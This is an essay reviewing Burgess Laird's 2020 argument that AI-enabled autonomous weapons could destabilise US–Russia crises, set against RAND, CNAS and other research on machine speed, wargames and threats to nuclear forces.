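# Burgess Laird and the debate on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation

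## Laird's writings and the idea of crisis stability

Burgess Laird is a US defence researcher who writes about how crises between nuclear powers turn into wars, and how those wars grow. In June 2020, while working at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation with long ties to the US military, he published a short essay on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Laird argued that such weapons could make a confrontation between the United States and Russia harder to keep peaceful, and could push a conventional (non-nuclear) war towards nuclear use. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn at RAND, and researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had already studied AI and nuclear risk.

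### Career and *War Control*

Laird's background is in nuclear strategy and force planning rather than computing. The career note in his *War Control* (2017) lists senior posts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, the consultancy Hicks & Associates, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, where US scientists design nuclear weapons. He also spent more than six years as a strategy analyst in the Pentagon's policy office and advised the 2009 congressional commission on US strategic posture. In 2009 he also wrote a guide to the challenges facing President Obama's agenda for abolishing nuclear weapons. Carnegie Council mentions the guide alongside his posts at RAND and Johns Hopkins University.

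*War Control*, released in March 2017 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is Laird's longest solo study of escalation. In 2008, Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND had read Chinese military writings up to 2005 and judged their treatment of escalation "undertheorized". To see whether that had changed, Laird studied texts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses to teach its officers. He does not read Mandarin and worked from English translations, which he admitted made him a little like someone searching at night only where there are streetlights.

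Laird found that Chinese strategists were writing far more about escalation than before, under headings such as "war control". The PLA authors worried mainly that an uncontrolled local war would derail China's economic development, whereas US strategists worry that a crisis could end in nuclear war. Laird added a point the PLA authors did not make, that a slump could threaten the Communist Party's legitimacy.

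The finding most relevant to Laird's later work is that PLA authors believed commanders can control a war if they follow the correct processes and scientific principles, and that better surveillance, command systems and precision weapons had made this easier. Laird thought this belief contradicted experience, and he noted that some Americans share it. CNAS (2017) summarised his worry as one about overconfidence, which can lead to inadvertent escalation. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts that the actor did not expect to escalate the conflict. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, distinguishes this from accidental escalation, which begins with an unintended event, such as a launch caused by a faulty circuit.

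Laird's example of the danger is a PLA concept called "inexorable momentum". The texts advise commanders to take a series of increasingly threatening steps, including missile launch exercises, until the adversary concludes that China will fight and backs down. An adversary could just as well conclude that China had already decided on war, and escalate first. Laird found no discussion of that possibility, and no distinction between deliberate escalation and the inadvertent and accidental kinds. PLA authors recommended early attacks on satellites and computer networks because they considered the risk of escalation comparatively low. They also discussed launch on warning (firing nuclear missiles once an attack is detectable but before the warheads land) without weighing the chance of a false alarm.

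*War Control* is decent evidence of what the PLA teaches but much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis. It draws on teaching texts rather than war plans, and Laird conceded that classified documents may go further. He also cited David Gompert and Phillip Saunders, who suspect that Chinese authors deliberately avoid discussing escalation in space and cyberspace because they would rather not relieve American fears. At the end, he allowed that Chinese thinking may be well developed but unwelcome to Americans. He advised officials to spend their time reading Chinese military texts rather than holding still more confidence-building meetings, which he thought could make the United States look irresolute.

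The political scientist Alexander George described a conflict between military logic, under which commanders protect their forces, raise readiness and seize the initiative, and the needs of crisis management, which requires leaders to slow events down to give diplomats time to work. Laird first used this distinction in 2017 to criticise Chinese doctrine, then used it in his 2020 essay to criticise American weapons.

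### What makes a crisis stable

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the losses and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Crisis stability is the degree to which mutual deterrence holds when dangerous adversaries confront each other. Laird took this definition from Morgan, who described the aim as building and positioning forces so that a state can "avoid war without backing down".

A hypothetical case shows how a crisis can become unstable even though nobody wants a war. Two nuclear-armed neighbours, Arden and Brule, quarrel over a strait. Both keep their missiles at a few open bases, where a surprise attack would destroy most of them. Arden's leaders fear such an attack and order their launchers into the countryside. Analysts in Brule see the movement on satellite images. Dispersal protects missiles, but Arden would also disperse them before attacking, so Brule's leaders put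 their bombers on alert. Arden's generals report the alert as a possible preparation for war.

As a rough illustration, suppose Arden loses nothing if there is peace, 40 if it strikes first (because Brule retaliates with its few surviving missiles), and 100 if Brule strikes first. If Arden's leaders believe Brule is about to attack with probability *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. Striking first means a loss of 40 whatever Brule was planning. Once *p* rises above 0.4, attacking looks less harmful than waiting, even to a government that would much prefer peace. Brule's leaders can make the same calculation. They also know that Arden's leaders are making it, which raises their own estimate of the chance of an attack.

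Suppose instead that both countries keep half their missiles on submarines that no attacker can find. Each now has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Striking first now brings devastating retaliation, a loss of, say, 95, so Arden's leaders would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. The crisis is much more stable, even though the quarrel over the strait is just as bitter.

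The sum helps show where a new weapon could do harm, although real leaders do not calculate like this and nobody can measure *p*. The weapon could reduce the expected losses from striking first, increase those from waiting, or make an enemy attack seem more likely. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, Roberts's (2021) literature review for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quotes a 2018 workshop whose participants listed similar dangers: a perceived advantage in striking first, and fear of a pre-emptive attack. They also listed a danger that the sum omits, the belief that leaders cannot manage the conflict and that escalation is inevitable.

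Strategic stability is the wider condition in which nuclear rivals see no need to start or escalate a war. Some writers reserve the term for the absence of any incentive to launch a nuclear first strike, while others extend it to the whole international environment. Roberts complains that many authors call new technologies destabilising without explaining how or why, and wrongly assume general agreement on what strategic stability requires.

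### The essay of June 2020

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) claimed that developing and deploying AI-enabled autonomous weapons is likely to raise significant risks of instability and escalation in future confrontations between the United States and Russia, and explained how and why. The website Russia Matters published the piece on 2 June 2020 with a note that the opinions were solely the author's, and RAND (2020) reposted it the next day under the label "Commentary".

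Laird began by questioning forecasts such as President Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He considered them exaggerated and wrote that, nuclear weapons apart, history gives good reason to doubt predictions that an invention will revolutionise war. He defined autonomous weapons by who picks the target, which excludes remotely piloted drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, although a photograph of a Reaper illustrates the essay. Other definitions exist, and Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, treats the question as still in dispute.

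Laird did not deny that the weapons would be useful. US planners expected them to act faster than crewed systems and to keep working when an enemy jams the radio links that today's drones depend on. They also hoped to field swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap vehicles, with fewer casualties and fewer pilots to pay. Most of the dangers Laird described would arise only if the weapons worked as the planners hoped.

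He doubted that Russia would try to match them. Its economy was shrinking, by a forecast 5.5 per cent in 2020, and it had seldom copied American capabilities since the Cold War. He expected it to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles instead. This prediction appears in the essay's background section, but it is important to the argument. If Russia responds to better American conventional forces by relying more on its nuclear ones, a conventional war it is losing can become nuclear in fewer steps.

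Laird then gave four ways in which autonomous weapons could undermine stability, and said that there were others:

1. A state facing weapons that operate at machine speed, a pace of decision and action faster than people can follow or direct, would fear a sudden and crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first, or to escalate if war had already begun.
2. Once fighting outpaces political decision-making, leaders could lose the time they need for diplomacy and, with it, control over escalation.
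3. Russia's leaders would probably see the weapons as adding to an American capacity for conventional counterforce, the use of non-nuclear weapons to destroy or weaken an adversary's nuclear forces, and might use nuclear weapons while they still could.
4. Signals of restraint or resolve could go wrong, because weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opening might respond to an enemy's pause by attacking harder.

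He thought the threat to Russia's nuclear forces should perhaps worry policymakers most.

Laird recommended only that policymakers consider, while the weapons were still at an early stage, whether the hoped-for military advantages were worth the risks of instability and escalation. He proposed no ban, treaty or technical limits. Since 2012, US policy had already required designers to leave commanders appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Laird's question is more basic, because a weapon can meet that requirement and still frighten an adversary into attacking first.

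In the essay, Laird relied on Morgan for the definition of crisis stability, on George for the tension between military and political needs, and on the Georgetown scholar Caitlin Talmadge for the argument about nuclear forces. He added one hypothetical war in the Baltics, but he presented no new data, ran no wargame and put no probability on any of the four dangers. His claims, mostly worded with "could" and "is likely to", describe plausible mechanisms, but nobody knows how often they would operate. Evidence on related questions has been slow to arrive. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) still describes the effect of unmanned systems on leaders' readiness to use lethal force as unclear.

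The general thesis was not new in 2020 either. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, had argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily and set off an arms race, increasing crisis instability and the risk of escalation. They concluded that these dangers justify a critical stance towards the weapons, a firmer position than any Laird recommended. Leys had worked through five scenarios in which the weapons might change the course of a crisis between the United States and an adversary. Laird limited his argument to the United States and Russia, and tried to describe how American weapons would look to Russia.

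Scholars seem to have paid the essay little attention. A limited search found only one academic citation, in a 2024 machine-learning conference paper by Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* lists the essay among four references for the statement that autonomous weapons are becoming a revolutionary military technology. The citation is odd because that statement is close to the kind of claim Laird had told his readers to distrust.

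Citations of the essay are hard to find in other authors' work on the same subject. Sacks, writing about autonomous weapons and deterrence between the United States and China, cites *War Control* and *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak et al., 2020), a separate RAND report that Laird wrote with eight colleagues, but not the essay. In February 2026 Philip Tracy published an article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, on whether autonomous and automated weapons drive escalation. He shared Laird's worry about the acceleration of war and the loss of time for diplomacy, but his bibliography contains nothing by Laird. Direct replies to the essay are also hard to find, so the most useful objections come from people who studied the same dangers without responding to Laird.

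## Machine speed and the pressure to strike first

Two of Laird's four arguments depend on the speed of autonomous weapons. In one, frightened leaders choose to escalate because they think waiting would be worse. In the other, leaders want to hold back, but the fighting moves too fast for them to do so. A policy of reassurance might calm leaders in the first case, but it would not slow the fighting in the second.

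### Inside the opponent's decision loop

Armed forces wanted to decide faster than their opponents long before AI. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle, usually called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. If one side completes the cycle in a minute and the other needs ten, the slower side's orders are out of date. Its guns fire at positions the enemy has left, and by the time it learns that it missed, the enemy has moved again. Officers call this getting inside the opponent's loop.

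According to Laird, US planners expected swarms of autonomous weapons to outpace an enemy's decisions on a new scale, coordinating thousands of decisions and adjusting to enemy moves without waiting for instructions. Laird accepted that this would be an advantage against a state such as Iraq or Serbia, but he thought it dangerous against Russia because a government struggling to keep up would also control nuclear weapons.

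George's distinction between military logic and crisis management applies here. A commander wants the enemy confused and unable to respond, but a president trying to end the same war needs the enemy's leaders to notice an offer, discuss it and get orders to their forces in time. A weapon that serves the commander very well can therefore make it harder for the president to end the war.

### Fear of a sudden attack

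Laird argues that a state that knows its adversary has weapons that make decisions at machine speed would feel pressure to attack first. It would fear a sudden attack that could cripple its forces, and it would expect to have little time to choose a response. If it waited, it might have to fight back from a much weaker position. Once a war had begun, the fear of losing at machine speed would give the state a reason to escalate, possibly to nuclear use.

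In the earlier example, the imaginary state of Arden would lose 40 by striking first and 100 if Brule did, so Arden would do better to attack if the probability of a Brule attack was above 0.4. If Brule fielded autonomous weapons that raised Arden's loss from a surprise attack to 160, that threshold would fall to 0.25. Arden's leaders would also have less time to check their estimate of the probability.

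Laird did not defend every step of this argument. A machine may choose a target in a fraction of a second, but a drone may still take an hour to fly there. A defender's warning time depends on distance, stealth and the speed of the vehicle as well as on the speed of the decision. It is also unclear what the frightened state would gain by attacking. Pre-emption makes sense only if it removes much of the threat, and a swarm of cheap, scattered vehicles is a poor target. The state might do better to hit the ships, airfields or command posts that support the swarm, but Laird did not discuss this. Sacks suggests that the side with the more lethal autonomous weapons gains a growing first-strike advantage. In a confrontation between the United States and Russia, that side would probably be the United States, so Russia could have good reason to fear an attack but no good way to forestall one.

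Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later served in the Pentagon, examined the same fear a year before Laird. His article "When Speed Kills" (2019) considered how faster operations and reduced human control could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz restates the argument that countries may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even to avoid the destruction of their leadership.

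Horowitz and Laird agree about the fear but emphasise different responses to it. In Laird's account, a frightened state attacks or escalates. Horowitz emphasises that it may adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, which means authorising lower-ranking commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. A government could make such a change in peacetime, years before any crisis, and a false alarm could then start an unintended nuclear war. Horowitz's argument applies even if a successful first strike is impossible, as long as a government doubts it would have time to respond.

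Horowitz also argues that AI could have the opposite effect. If algorithms can recognise a missile launch sooner, leaders get back some of the time that faster weapons take away. The extra time would help them deliberate rather than rely on quick intuition. Whether the gain would outweigh the loss depends on how early the warning comes and whether it is correct.

### When fighting outruns politics

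Laird supposed that autonomous weapons, together with hypersonic missiles and other advanced arms, would speed up military action until it overtook political decision-making. Leaders need time to exchange messages and look for ways out. If several rounds of attack and counterattack take place while they are still discussing the first, they lose control of the war and how far it escalates, even if nobody panics.

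Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, reached a similar conclusion in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They noted that Chinese scholars call the point when combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". They also described a danger that Laird left out. Every war includes friendly fire, civilian deaths and bad judgement by junior officers, and today people usually have time to contain the consequences. If machines control escalation, such mistakes could grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervenes. The war could also become harder to end for the same reason.

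In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre argued that competition could lead a military to hand control to machines against its own preference, because it expected its rival to do so. When he was US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors built "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Horowitz and Scharre thought the same pressure could apply to software that advises commanders, and that believing in machine-dominated war could help to bring it about. But they did not think an arms race was under way. They described military AI in 2021 as routine adoption of new technology, with modest spending and limited near-term uses.

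Their paper describes the days before a war more concretely than Laird's essay does. Leaders can tell a ship's captain to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and rely on the captain's common sense to balance the two. An autonomous vessel follows its programming even when the situation has changed and the rules no longer fit, so leaders who send one commit themselves in advance to actions they might not want. Drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

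Scharre's best-known version of this danger is the "flash war", which he discusses in his book *Army of None* (2018). The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another. The crash erased about a trillion dollars in value, most of which returned the same day. In a flash war, one side's autonomous systems would respond to a movement or an accident, the other side's systems would respond to that, and the exchange would escalate in a way neither government intended.

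The comparison with automated trading supports Laird's claim that events can move too fast for the people responsible to control them. It offers much less support for his argument that fear could lead a country to strike first, since trading programs do not act out of fear. A battlefield is also quite different from a stock exchange. Trading programs share one electronic market, where each sale changes the price for everyone almost at once, while weapons have to travel, find their targets and reload, which gives people some chance to intervene.

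In another way, the comparison with financial markets is too reassuring. Exchanges can suspend trading, and in 2010 a five-second halt in one futures market gave prices room to recover. No authority can pause a war between nuclear powers like this or reverse the deaths afterward.

The analogy fits cyber and electronic warfare best. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, observed in December 2020 that defenders in these fields have to let machines respond on their own because waiting for a person would make the defence fail. A flash war that began in computer networks could still stop short of nuclear use, as long as launching nuclear weapons required a human decision. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a person in the loop for that decision. A flash war would therefore need a further step to become nuclear, and the changes in launch posture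 that Horowitz fears could be one such step.

### The RAND wargame

The closest thing to a test of these ideas is the wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report Laird wrote with eight RAND colleagues. The wargame simulated a future conflict in East Asia that pitted China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all using large numbers of autonomous systems. Russia was not involved. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation described the moves in detail.

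China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously, and China watched without taking action.

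China next tried to blockade Japan, but its AI sent a single destroyer to a single port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

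China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet near the Senkakus. Missile defences stopped part of it, but the fleet suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American players indicated that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

RAND reported four findings from the game:

- Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.
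- Replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to allies.
- Players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve.
- The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The last finding supports Laird most directly, but the sequence of moves gives little evidence that speed drove the escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributed it mainly to two other factors. The Americans could not understand why an AI would blockade one port with one ship, and attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed to carry little risk because nobody would die. China's attacks on uncrewed targets fit the definition of inadvertent escalation, since they were deliberate and China may not have expected the allies to kill a submarine crew in response. Yet the allies made that decision after a failed blockade, a sunken ship and a downed aircraft, so they seem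 to have acted because they lost patience, not because they were short of time.

RAND's researchers also distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is physically exposed to attack. They thought escalation was less likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, because people can intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. They thought it was much more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, while China was closer to the more dangerous one, with AI directing operations and a crew in the submarine.

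The disadvantage of the safer arrangement was that the allies kept having to react, while China largely chose when to escalate. In a small version of Work's dilemma, a military planner could take this as a reason for caution about machine decisions, or as a reason to delegate more decisions to machines to avoid losing the initiative.

### Weighing and using the result

RAND called the report exploratory and limited it to conventional crises and conflicts, so the game offers no direct evidence about nuclear use. RAND recommended wargaming more scenarios and assessing how escalatory new systems and operating concepts might be. The game is also not an independent check on Laird, because he helped write the report. Machine speed is hard to represent in the game because the players think and talk at human speed.

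Other researchers have explained how much such a game can prove. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warned analysts against reusing combat games to study deterrence or escalation control, because political questions require different information from military ones. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, published a more favourable view, that a game played once or twice is valuable partly for showing how and why players reach their decisions. By that standard RAND's game was useful, because it revealed the low threshold for attacking uncrewed ships, which Laird's essay does not mention. But it cannot show how often escalation would happen. That requires games built like experiments, which a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks described as controlling variables and running many times to test a specific hypothesis.

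*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, used a set of randomised crisis games run in 2023. It found that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to change how players perceived the risk of escalation. This counts against Laird's argument about fear, which assumes that an opponent's AI-enabled forces will alarm a government enough to change its choices. The finding has little bearing on the risk of losing control, since a war can escalate too fast for leaders to manage even if they felt no special alarm at the start.

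Some later writers have drawn firmer conclusions from RAND's wargame than RAND did. Sacks cites the report for the claim that recent wargames "have demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than people do. RAND made a similar point but wrote only that machines would "likely" be worse at it, and listed it among the implications for deterrence, not among the insights from the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation was more careful, noting that results depend on who plays and that a real conflict might not follow the same course.

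Sacks also saw a possible benefit in the players' use of autonomy settings. If a navy switches a blockade to autonomous operation and tells its adversary so, the adversary knows that no officer will hesitate when its ships cross the line. This could prevent an attack, but only if the weapons perform reliably and the adversary believes they will. In RAND's game, autonomous missile defence was at most a mild signal. China let the exercise proceed, then blockaded Japan.

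### Does planning for defeat answer Laird?

Horowitz responds to the worry about speed by arguing that countries already include conventional defeat in their nuclear war plans. Those plans often assume that things have gone badly and that time is short. He argues that even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

This is a good answer to the view that fast defeat would leave leaders facing a situation they had never imagined. It also gives the winning side a reason for restraint, because NATO commanders who know that Russia might use nuclear weapons when facing defeat have a reason not to pursue a quick victory. And a state whose nuclear forces would survive the loss of a conventional battle does not have to use them at once. Horowitz stresses this point, and expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous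 risks with AI.

But a plan to use nuclear weapons after a conventional defeat is part of what Laird feared. Having the plan may make the decision less panicked without making it less likely, and faster weapons could bring leaders to that decision sooner. The winning side can also show restraint only if its leaders can slow their own forces, and Laird thought they could lose that ability. So the reply weakens the argument about fear, particularly for a state with secure nuclear forces, but has little effect on the argument about lost control. Laird's third argument depends on an exception that Horowitz allows. Where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a purely conventional attack could put nuclear forces at risk.

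Neither side has much evidence. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* gives reason for caution about any single cause, because deterrence depends on what the adversary perceives, and differences in information, strategic culture and individual psychology can make it fail even without AI.

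### Remedies for speed and accidents

Horowitz and Scharre favour confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of a war neither wants. These measures usually involve transparency, notification or monitoring, and CNAS notes that states can take them alone or by agreement. Horowitz lists the common forms as sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting military readiness.

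One proposal is an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The older agreement used notification and information-sharing to reduce misunderstandings between warships, and Horowitz credits it with lowering the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The new one would give states a forum to tell each other about autonomous systems in the field. This could help after a malfunction, because a government will find it hard to convince a rival that a software error was really an error.

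Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. An outsider cannot see how autonomous a vehicle is, and governments may refuse to share details that reveal their capabilities or help a rival improve its own. The agreement also deals mainly with accidents, whereas both of Laird's arguments about speed apply to weapons that work as intended. Limits on readiness would address his concern more directly. For example, an agreement to keep swarms a certain distance from a border would give both governments more warning and less reason to fear a sudden attack.

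Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which uncrewed vehicles met Chinese ones at sea and in the air. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China rejected them, or accepted them and then broke them. CNAS considered the existing air and sea rules inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed craft.

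International rules are further off. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, but in 2020 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation said it was unclear whether the talks would produce an effective framework. It expected arms control to be much harder than for nuclear weapons, because autonomous systems often use civilian technology and many are software with no physical form. The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding instrument.

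## Conventional attacks that appear to threaten nuclear forces

Laird's third argument centres on shared command systems, the exception Horowitz allows. Even a slow conventional campaign could frighten Russia's leaders if it destroyed equipment that their nuclear forces also need.

### Targets with two uses

Radars, air defences and command networks are natural targets in a conventional war because they direct the missiles and aircraft that threaten the attacker. In Russia, many of them also serve the nuclear forces. Early-warning radars detect incoming missiles, air defences protect bases, and command networks carry launch orders. An attacker trying only to win the conventional war may therefore weaken Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Russian leaders cannot be sure whether this is intentional. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) see a similar risk in space, where conventional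 and nuclear forces can depend on the same surveillance satellites.

Laird thought American missile defences would make the fear worse. Defences that can stop a few dozen warheads would do little against Russia's full arsenal, but they could be very effective against the warheads that survived a successful attack. Moscow would therefore tend to see the attacking weapons and the missile defences as parts of one plan. It already viewed American precision weapons this way, so Laird expected it to view autonomous weapons similarly.

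He credited the idea to Caitlin Talmadge, whose *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) asked whether a conventional war with the United States could lead China to use nuclear weapons. She argued that the war would endanger China's ability to retaliate, and that wartime conditions could make Chinese leaders especially pessimistic about the danger. They might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them or preparing a nuclear strike, and consider limited nuclear use their least bad option, despite their policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

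Talmadge thought the same dilemma could arise with other nuclear-armed adversaries, so Laird could reasonably apply it to Russia, though it doesn't fit Russia exactly. Russia's arsenal is far larger than China's, which should make its leaders harder to frighten, but Russia, unlike China, has no policy against using nuclear weapons first.

The fear would also have some basis in US policy. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Talmadge (2019) explained that the United States seeks counterforce weapons and missile defences to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. Its likely aim is to make China worry that, in a crisis, Americans could tolerate the risk of escalation better than the Chinese could. A government that wants its rivals to worry about this will struggle to persuade them during a war that a strike on a particular radar had no nuclear purpose.

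In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) describes the underlying problem as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. A nuclear power may build a conventional weapon for defence, but its adversary may still see that weapon as a threat to the survival of its own nuclear forces.

### Kaliningrad around 2030

Laird set his example in the Baltics around 2030. Russian troops have invaded, and NATO is trying to drive them out. Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the coast between Poland and Lithuania, contains air defences and command posts that stand in the way, so NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons to suppress them.

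NATO's officers would consider this an ordinary step, since air campaigns usually begin with the enemy's air defences. Leaders in Moscow could see it as the start of a larger plan to break up the air defence and command networks on which Russia's strategic nuclear arsenal relies. They would feel pressure to use some of their nuclear options now if they expected to have fewer later, even if they did not think the plan had already succeeded.

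Kaliningrad also has a Voronezh radar, one of the large stations that warn Russia of a missile attack. Laird did not mention it, though it would have made his scenario more alarming. A campaign that damaged the station, even by mistake, would weaken Russia's ability to detect missiles approaching from the west during a war with NATO.

The scenario is less convincing as an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. Cruise missiles and crewed aircraft could attack the same sites and cause the same fear. Swarms might disable more sites at once and keep working under jamming, and NATO leaders might order the attack more readily because it would put no pilots at risk. These are differences of degree, and Laird claimed little more than that. He wrote that the new weapons could "further cement" a view Moscow already held.

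Talmadge's later work also gives reason not to overstate the weapons' role. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she examined three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new technology is the main cause of escalation that would not otherwise have happened. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* describes one of the cases, a 1954 NATO strategy called MC 48. NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation when it could barely carry it out, and policymakers became more cautious as its capabilities improved. Talmadge concluded that political decisions drive escalation and that technology can make it possible. She allowed that technology can matter more in inadvertent escalation, the kind Laird feared, especially if it makes striking first look advantageous. Even so, the most important decision in his Baltic war scenario is whether to attack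 sites that Russia's nuclear forces use, and NATO's political leaders could forbid such attacks whatever weapons they had.

### Finding the launchers

Two years before Laird's essay, two of his RAND colleagues, Geist and Lohn (2018), studied a more direct threat to nuclear forces in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, in which specialists in nuclear security and AI considered how AI might strengthen or weaken nuclear stability by 2040. The first workshop began with imagined political crises because Geist and Lohn thought future world politics was easier to predict than the future of AI. In one of these crises, an arms control treaty collapses and Russia gains a significant nuclear advantage over the United States.

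The participants agreed that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted these opinions into three groups. "Complacents" thought the relevant tasks too difficult even for advanced AI, partly because good data would be scarce and an enemy would use decoys. "Alarmists" thought AI could expose nuclear forces that now seem safe, or could frighten governments merely by appearing able to do so. Some of them would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an opponent can fool AI, which may make a state feel safer if it knows how to deceive the enemy's tracking software, but may tempt it to attack if it thinks it can deceive the enemy's warning system.

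At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, disagreed because it thought most machine learning was inherently vulnerable to deception. Geist and Lohn admitted that the Complacents may have been underrepresented, since the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most in their field.

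Geist and Lohn illustrated the problem with a RAND model of attacks on mobile missile launchers, the large vehicles that carry nuclear missiles along roads. Russia and China rely on these launchers because an enemy cannot aim at a fixed point. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, the launcher can drive away before a weapon arrives.

A simplified calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose a launcher can travel at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction. Ten minutes after the attacker last saw it, it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of that position, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After three minutes, it could be anywhere within 1.5 kilometres, an area of about 7 square kilometres. A weapon that destroys everything within 1 kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, so by area alone the attacker would need at least 25 weapons after ten minutes and 3 after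 three minutes. AI can shorten the time it takes to recognise the launcher and pass on its position, but the launcher can still move while the missile is in flight.

RAND's model gave these results for a single launcher:

- With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads (each with the explosive force of 475,000 tonnes of TNT) delivered by submarine-launched Trident II missiles.
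- With 100-kiloton warheads, it would need five.
- With accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would need one or two.
- With flight times of only a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough.

At the first rate, an attack on 100 dispersed launchers would take 300 large nuclear warheads, and the attacker would have to know where all 100 were at the same time. The last result worried Geist and Lohn. A threat to attack with conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war, so a state that could destroy launchers this way would have a powerful means of coercion. However, it would need to station its forces very close to the launchers, and its chances to attack would last only minutes. The attacker would be under pressure to act quickly, and the defender would see hostile forces gathering near its borders and might decide to use its missiles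 before it lost them. The calculations come from unpublished RAND research, so outsiders cannot check their assumptions.

Geist and Lohn's most important claim, which does not depend on the exact numbers, is that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilising. They also argued that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does. Engineers may know that their system loses half the launchers whenever it rains, but the other side's generals do not, and they have good reason to assume the worst. Those generals may build more missiles or plan to launch them earlier, even if the side with the tracking system has no intention of attacking.

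Like Geist and Lohn, Laird argued that leaders who doubt that their nuclear forces will survive may use them early. But he was concerned with attacks on the radars and networks that support the forces, which could leave every launcher intact, while Geist and Lohn were concerned with threats to the launchers themselves. Most of the objections since then concern the danger from tracking launchers, so they apply less to Laird's argument.

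### Tracking, striking and hiding

Horowitz objects that an attacker who can locate a launcher may still be unable to destroy it. The attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to the strike forces, and hit them before they moved, all while the defender tried to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

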